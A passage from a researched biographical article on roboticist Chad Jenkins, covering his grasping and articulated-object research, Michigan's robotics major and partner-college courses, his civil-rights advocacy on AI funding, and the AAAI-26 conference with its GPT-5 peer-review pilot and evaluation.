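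OVAL-Grasp gives the task to a language model, GPT-4o, which lists the parts to hold and the parts to avoid. A second model, PartGLEE, finds those parts in the camera image. The software builds a heatmap, adding points for parts to hold and subtracting them for parts to avoid, according to PartGLEE's confidence. A separate program proposes grasps for the whole object. Each grasp's score is the heatmap value where the gripper would touch the object plus the value at the point nearest the gripper's line of approach. The robot uses the grasp with the highest score.

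Tong and colleagues tested OVAL-Grasp on a Fetch robot with 20 household objects and three tasks for each. It chose the right part in 95 per cent of trials and lifted the object by that part in 78.3 per cent. ShapeGrasp, the better of two comparison methods, achieved 73.3 and 66.7 per cent, even though the researchers gave it the exact outline of the object. In 15 cluttered scenes, OVAL-Grasp chose the right part 80 per cent of the time, but that test did not include grasping.

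The result depended heavily on the language model. On a smaller set of objects, replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut correct choices from 95 to 58.3 per cent. The system took about 20 seconds per grasp, planned only one step and could not detect a failed grasp. The cabinet system, by contrast, could look again when it was uncertain.

*SPLATART* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) builds models of jointed objects from photographs. It uses Gaussian splats, which represent an object as many soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. The software makes one splat of the object in each of two positions, such as a laptop open and nearly closed, and uses labelled images to assign each blob to a part. It then works out how each part moved by shifting the blobs until the drawn images match the photographs.

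SPLATART looks for joints only after this. For each pair of parts, it tries a hinge and a slide, keeps whichever fits the movement better, and rejects both if the error is too large. The finished model can show the object in positions that were not in the photographs. Lewis and colleagues kept the joints separate from the shapes so that others could add more complicated joints later.

On ten test objects, SPLATART's average error in the direction of the joint axis was 1.33 degrees, compared with 10.17 for PARIS and 0.14 for DTA, two older methods. SPLATART reproduced the shapes of the fixed parts more accurately than either, helped by part labels it received as input. It had trouble with the inside of a refrigerator, which the images showed poorly. It also took a lot of manual work, as the researchers labelled 90 images for one real hand clamp.

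### The undergraduate robotics major

Planning for Michigan's robotics major began in 2019 with the question of what a future roboticist should study. In *The Michigan Robotics Undergraduate Curriculum* (Jenkins, Atkins and colleagues, 2023), Jenkins jokes that the answer used to be majors in mechanical engineering, electrical engineering, computer science and mathematics, with a minor in psychology. Students often had to wait until their third or fourth year to take a robotics course. A bachelor's degree in engineering followed by a master's in robotics took six years.

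The university's market research also showed demand for the degree. As many as 40 per cent of current students were interested in a robotics major or minor, and a quarter of the applicants who had turned Michigan down said a robotics degree might have changed their decision.

Jenkins led the creation of the major and was its founding chair. The state's association of public universities approved it in June 2022, and it opened that autumn. It was the first robotics major at a top-ten US engineering school, but other universities already had one, including Worcester Polytechnic Institute from 2007. The curriculum is organised around what a robot has to do, which is to sense, reason and act, and around how it works with people. The original plan had these stages:

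| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Introductory courses | Linear algebra with programming; artificial intelligence and programming; designing and building a robot |
| Gateway course | How people's abilities and behaviour should affect a robot's design |
| Core, at least three of five courses | Sensors and signals; building robots; robot operating systems; mapping and navigation; human-robot interaction |
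| Electives | At least 20 credits of technical courses, such as walking robots or control by nerve signals |
| Final project | A course in technical communication, then a project with an outside client |

Students can replace the introductory robotics courses with the engineering college's ordinary ones, so those who discover robotics late do not fall behind. Jenkins taught the programming course every autumn from 2021 to 2024. Its students learn to program by making a mobile robot navigate using search methods that compare possible routes. The department built its own teaching robots, called MBots, for about $360 each and had 225 in use in autumn 2022.

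Jenkins and colleagues describe the programme's priorities as "equity and excellence". By equity they mean that students' success should depend on their ability and drive, not on their high school. This is one reason first-year students can take linear algebra before calculus. They use it straight away, for instance to build 3D maps from laser measurements. The change should help students from schools with little advanced mathematics, although they still have to pass calculus to complete the degree. University of Michigan's *Undergraduate robotics program starts enrollment this fall* gives another reason for the emphasis on equity, which is that companies need roboticists who can help prevent their products from discriminating unfairly.

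By August 2023 more than 100 students had declared the major and two had completed it. A Michigan Robotics page that includes figures for 2026 lists more than 175 current majors and 77 alumni. These numbers show steady demand but do not measure whether students from less well-equipped schools do as well as the rest. The department added five optional concentrations from autumn 2026, including perception and reasoning, human-robot interaction and robotic hardware.

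### Distributed Teaching Collaboratives

Through the Distributed Teaching Collaboratives, Jenkins sought to reach students at colleges without robotics staff, who benefit little from a new major in Ann Arbor. Michigan and its partner colleges develop and teach robotics courses together from open materials. The partners include two historically Black institutions, Morehouse College and Howard University, and Berea College in Kentucky, which charges no tuition and mainly serves students from Appalachia.

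The first partnership was with Morehouse, whose students took Michigan's linear algebra course at the same time as students in Ann Arbor. The Morehouse students joined lectures, discussions and office hours remotely. Berea followed in autumn 2021 with the course on artificial intelligence and programming. Staff at the partner colleges, including Dwane Joseph at Morehouse and Jasmine Jones at Berea, also helped create and teach the courses.

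The course notes and supporting materials are free to use, as rosbridge was for other developers to build on. In *Chad Jenkins named ACM Fellow*, Newman describes a flipped classroom, in which students study the material beforehand and work on problems in class. The courses are meant to be accessible to students who have never programmed. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Toyota Research Institute and Amazon paid for some of the early work.

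The evidence that the scheme works is thin. Jenkins and colleagues call the partnerships "thriving", but they helped set them up. Newman gives no figures for how many students at the partner colleges finished the courses, what grades they earned or how many went on to study or work in robotics. A useful evaluation would compare those results with those of similar students who had no access to the courses.

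## Professional service, public positions and present roles

Jenkins was trying to bring more people into robotics long before the Distributed Teaching Collaboratives. In 2007 he founded a robotics competition at the Tapia Celebration of Diversity in Computing, an annual US conference. Much of his later service also concerned bringing people from underrepresented groups into computing. In *2018 Board Nominee*, his candidate statement for the board of the Computing Research Association, he argued that funding for computing had neither kept up with the field's growth nor fully cultivated equal opportunity. He hoped to make equal opportunity and innovation reinforce each other.

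### Journals, societies and defence

Jenkins and Selma Šabanović were the founding co-editors-in-chief of *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, a journal about how people and robots communicate and work together. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computing researchers, publishes the journal. Tapia Conference's *Chad Jenkins* dates his editorship from 2016 to 2024, but his CV lists a 2017 start.

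He also sat on the Executive Council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). From 2019 to 2022 he served on the Computing Community Consortium, a part of CRA that proposes directions for computing research. On CRA's committee for widening participation, he helped found the Skip Ellis Early Career Award, named for Clarence "Skip" Ellis, the first Black American to earn a doctorate in computer science.

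Military agencies had supplied most of the money in Jenkins's main grants at Brown, and he kept his links with defence. In 2018 and 2019 he belonged to the Defense Science Study Group, which introduces academic scientists and engineers to US security problems. He later joined the board of trustees of CNA, a non-profit research organisation best known for its work for the US Navy.

### The Black in Computing letter

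On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a group of Black computer scientists published Black in Computing's *An Open Letter & Call to Action to the Computing Community* (2020). Jenkins helped write the letter and was one of its first signatories. The group asked the field to create workplaces and classrooms free of racism, to deal with the institutional causes that push Black people out of computing, and to look after the health of all students.

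The signatories' more specific requests concerned enforcement. They wanted organisations that receive public money to comply with existing civil rights laws, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and review bodies to collect data on whether companies and universities produce fair outcomes.

Their evidence was mainly their own experience. They described campus police and colleagues challenging Black students in laboratories, managers rating Black employees less favourably, and departments leaving "diversity" work to their only Black professor. They also argued that machine learning systems misidentify Black people as criminals and that algorithms carry segregation into housing, lending and hiring. The letter contains no figures or citations for these claims, so it describes the kinds of discrimination the signatories had faced but not how common each kind is.

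CRA circulated the letter, which more than 700 people signed, and CMD-IT, the organisation behind the Tapia conference, endorsed its call to action. Months later, the letter's initiators revisited it in *Reflections on Black in Computing*, an opinion article in ACM's magazine, and concluded that there had been "little real action beyond initial statements". This too was their own judgement, as they had not surveyed what organisations had done. They also asked universities to discipline people who create hostile environments and companies to change harmful policies, since publishing diversity figures had not helped.

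### Tying AI funding to civil rights law

In August 2020, Jenkins turned the letter's point about public money into a policy proposal. Congress was considering bills to spend up to $100 billion on AI and quantum computing. In *Before we put $100 billion into AI*, published in VentureBeat, he objected that the bills mentioned ethics, fairness and transparency, which are hard to define, but omitted equal opportunity, which has a more precise meaning in civil rights law.

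He argued that research grants pay for people as well as ideas. A funded laboratory trains students, some of whom go on to build products or teach the next generation. If laboratories exclude Black students, the companies that recruit from them will have few Black engineers. He therefore argued that the government should enforce existing civil rights law when it awards grants. Laboratories and degree programmes that are not diverse and do not provide equal opportunity would lose their eligibility for grants, as would researchers who have received millions of dollars in public money without ever successfully mentoring a Black student.

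Jenkins also argued for outside enforcement because scientists review one another's grant applications and benefit from the present system. He compared this to the police policing themselves. He suggested an independent agency as one possibility, adding that he was not a lawyer.

As evidence, he pointed to the lack of diversity at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Clearview and Amazon, and to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020. Police arrested Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, after a face recognition program wrongly matched him to a suspect. The case does not show that a more diverse development team would have prevented the mistake, and Jenkins gave no figures for the companies' staff.

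The proposal also goes further than "enforcing existing statutes" suggests. Jenkins distinguished between disparate treatment, which is open discrimination, and disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than others. Low numbers of Black graduates can be a sign of disparate impact, but they do not show which practice is responsible. A laboratory that graduates one doctoral student a year would also have too few graduates for its numbers to mean much. A workable rule would have to address both problems, though Jenkins called the solution simple on paper.

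### The next wave of AI and the cost of mistakes

*Next Wave Artificial Intelligence* (Jenkins, Lopresti and Mitchell, December 2020), a short paper for the Computing Community Consortium, makes a technical case for changing what the government funds. It divides the history of AI into waves. Early researchers wrote rules by hand, later ones used statistics, and those of the 2010s relied mainly on deep neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples.

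Jenkins and his co-authors considered these networks too brittle for wide use in areas such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. A network could fail in situations unlike its training data, absorb bias from that data, or give a wrong answer after someone made a subtle change to the input. Often not even its designers could explain its decisions. They recommended federal investment in several alternatives:

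- combining machine learning with existing scientific knowledge, so that a climate model, for instance, does not have to relearn physics;
- learning without human labels, partly by studying how young children learn;
- combining neural networks with models of probability and of cause and effect.

Jenkins and his co-authors also wanted universities and companies to reward ethical work, and researchers to help lawmakers decide who is liable when AI goes wrong. The liable party could be anyone from the theorist who devised an algorithm to the person operating the finished system. They saw an early tendency to blame the operator.

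The paper is a brief overview with no new experiments, and parts of it have dated. Large language models fit one of its recommendations because they learn mostly by predicting text, without a human label for each example. But they are still deep neural networks, and they have proved much more capable than the paper's account of deep learning would suggest. The Consortium returned to the subject in a 2025 white paper. Gill (2025), in *Envisioning the Next AI Revolution Beyond Current Paradigms*, quotes David Jensen, one of the white paper's authors, who called the current approach "incredibly successful" but "not the endpoint".

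Jenkins combined the social and technical arguments in a lecture, "That Ain't Right: AI Mistakes and Black Lives", which he gave at several institutions. In the abstract, published in Robohub's *Chad Jenkins’ talk* (2021), he asks who will bear the consequences of the likely mistakes and misuse of AI. He repeats the funding proposal and suggests building robots whose reasoning people can inspect. The University of Bremen's *That ain't right* reports that he gave many examples of unfair results to counter the belief that computers' decisions are automatically unbiased.

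His own research includes a small example of what he meant by inspection. In the cabinet experiment at Michigan, which used nonparametric belief propagation, the spread of the robot's guesses showed when its estimate of a drawer's position was uncertain. Jenkins ended the VentureBeat article by saying he would have more fun arguing for this method over neural networks.

### Running AAAI-26

Jenkins and Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta were program co-chairs of AAAI-26, the association's fortieth annual conference, held in Singapore in January 2026. They were responsible for choosing the papers. AAAI (2026) counted 30,948 submissions, up from 15,532 a year earlier, and accepted about 17.5 per cent. The review committee had about 26,000 ordinary members, 2,000 senior members and 500 area chairs.

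The growth also made cheating harder to detect. Conferences usually score each reviewer's similarity to each paper, then choose the assignments with the highest total score. Reviewers can exploit this by making themselves look like a good match for a friend's paper. AAAI designed a new assignment method to resist such manipulation and still handle the volume. The organisers also rejected 156 duplicate submissions. Software compared titles and abstracts, a language model checked the matches, and three people verified them.

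Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Lindsay Sanneman and Sarath Sreedharan chaired the conference's special track on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

### The AI review pilot

AAAI-26 was the first major conference to give every fully reviewed paper in its main track an official review written by AI. Earlier conference experiments were more limited. NeurIPS tested an AI assistant for authors' checklists in 2024, and ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on their reviews in 2025.

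In the first phase, each paper received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Reviewers could see it only after submitting their own. Senior members and area chairs used all the reviews to decide which papers would advance to a second phase with more human reviewers. AAAI also planned to use AI to summarise reviewers' discussions.

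Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system and its results. Jenkins is the last of the paper's thirteen authors. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked as follows:

1. Software converted each paper from PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because the model had misread these in tests that used only the PDF. GPT-5 received both versions.
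2. The model examined the paper in five stages. It looked at the story (the problem and whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run computer code to check results and mathematics, and search the web for related published work.
3. It combined its findings into a draft, compared the draft with the paper to find unsupported claims, and wrote a final version.
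4. A second model, o4-mini, looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The second model did not see the paper, so it could not check the review's facts.

The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits. Language models commonly invent references, but in a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, Biswas and colleagues found only one error, a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

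The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, both human and AI, on a scale from −2 to +2. They received 5,834 responses. AI reviews had the better average on six of nine criteria. The main differences were:

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
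| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

About 54 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 per cent did not. Among committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

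The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Others found the reviews too long or too concerned with small faults. Some respondents feared that authors would start writing to please the AI or that researchers would lose the skill of reviewing. Many objected in principle because they saw human effort and trust as essential to peer review.

The survey has several weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 responses about AI reviews, compared with nearly 23,000 papers. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, and may have judged those more kindly because only human reviewers gave scores that could lead to a paper's rejection. However, authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. The people who built and ran the system also evaluated it.

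Biswas and colleagues added a more controlled test. They had a language model insert 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, then checked how many the reviews identified. The full system found 500 (64 per cent), while GPT-5 with a single prompt found 336 (43 per cent). The gain was largest for errors in a paper's story, where detection rose from 35 to 67 per cent. For errors about significance, the dedicated stage found 53 per cent but the final review mentioned only 45 per cent, so the model dropped some correct criticisms when it combined its findings.

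The test supports the decision to use several stages. Human reviewers did not take it, so it does not compare them with AI, and it does not count false alarms. Errors inserted by a language model may also be easier or harder to find than those researchers make.

Later work is relevant to AAAI's decision to leave out scores. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three collections of past reviews. The models' accept-or-reject decisions did not consistently follow from their own criticisms. The models generally predicted the real decisions better from human reviewers' comments than from their own, which is partly to be expected because human reviews help determine those decisions. The main analysis used Qwen2.5-14B, a much weaker model than GPT-5. The paper also cites a 2026 pilot at NeurIPS as another controlled trial of language models in a conference's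 real review process.

### Honours and present posts

Jenkins became a Fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in the class of 2019 and a Fellow of AAAI in 2021. In 2024 he received the Richard A. Tapia Achievement Award, which recognises scholarship, civic science and work to diversify computing. ACM named him a 2025 Fellow, one of 71, for contributions to robot learning and to broadening participation in robotics and AI. The university announced the fellowship in January 2026.

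On 7 May 2026 he joined the board of Black in AI, a non-profit founded in 2017 that has more than 6,500 members in 119 countries. In its announcement (Black in AI, 2026), he returned to a theme of the 2020 letter: "For AI to work well for anyone, AI has to work well for everyone."

Several online biographies of Jenkins are out of date. CNA's *Professor Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, Ph.D*, for example, still has him as a journal editor and as associate director of Michigan's Robotics Institute. His main posts stand as follows:

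| Post | Status |
|---|---|
| Professor of robotics and of electrical engineering and computer science, University of Michigan | Current |
| Director, Black in AI | Current, since May 2026 |
| Member of the ACM Council | Held in January 2026 |
| Vice president for educational activities, IEEE Robotics and Automation Society | Held in January 2026 |
| Trustee, CNA | Held in January 2026 |
| Program co-chair, AAAI-26 | Ended with the conference in January 2026 |
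| Editor-in-chief, *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* | Ended in 2024 |

Newman's article on the ACM fellowship is the source for the three posts marked as held in January 2026. Black in AI's biography from May does not mention them, but it is short, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had left any of them.
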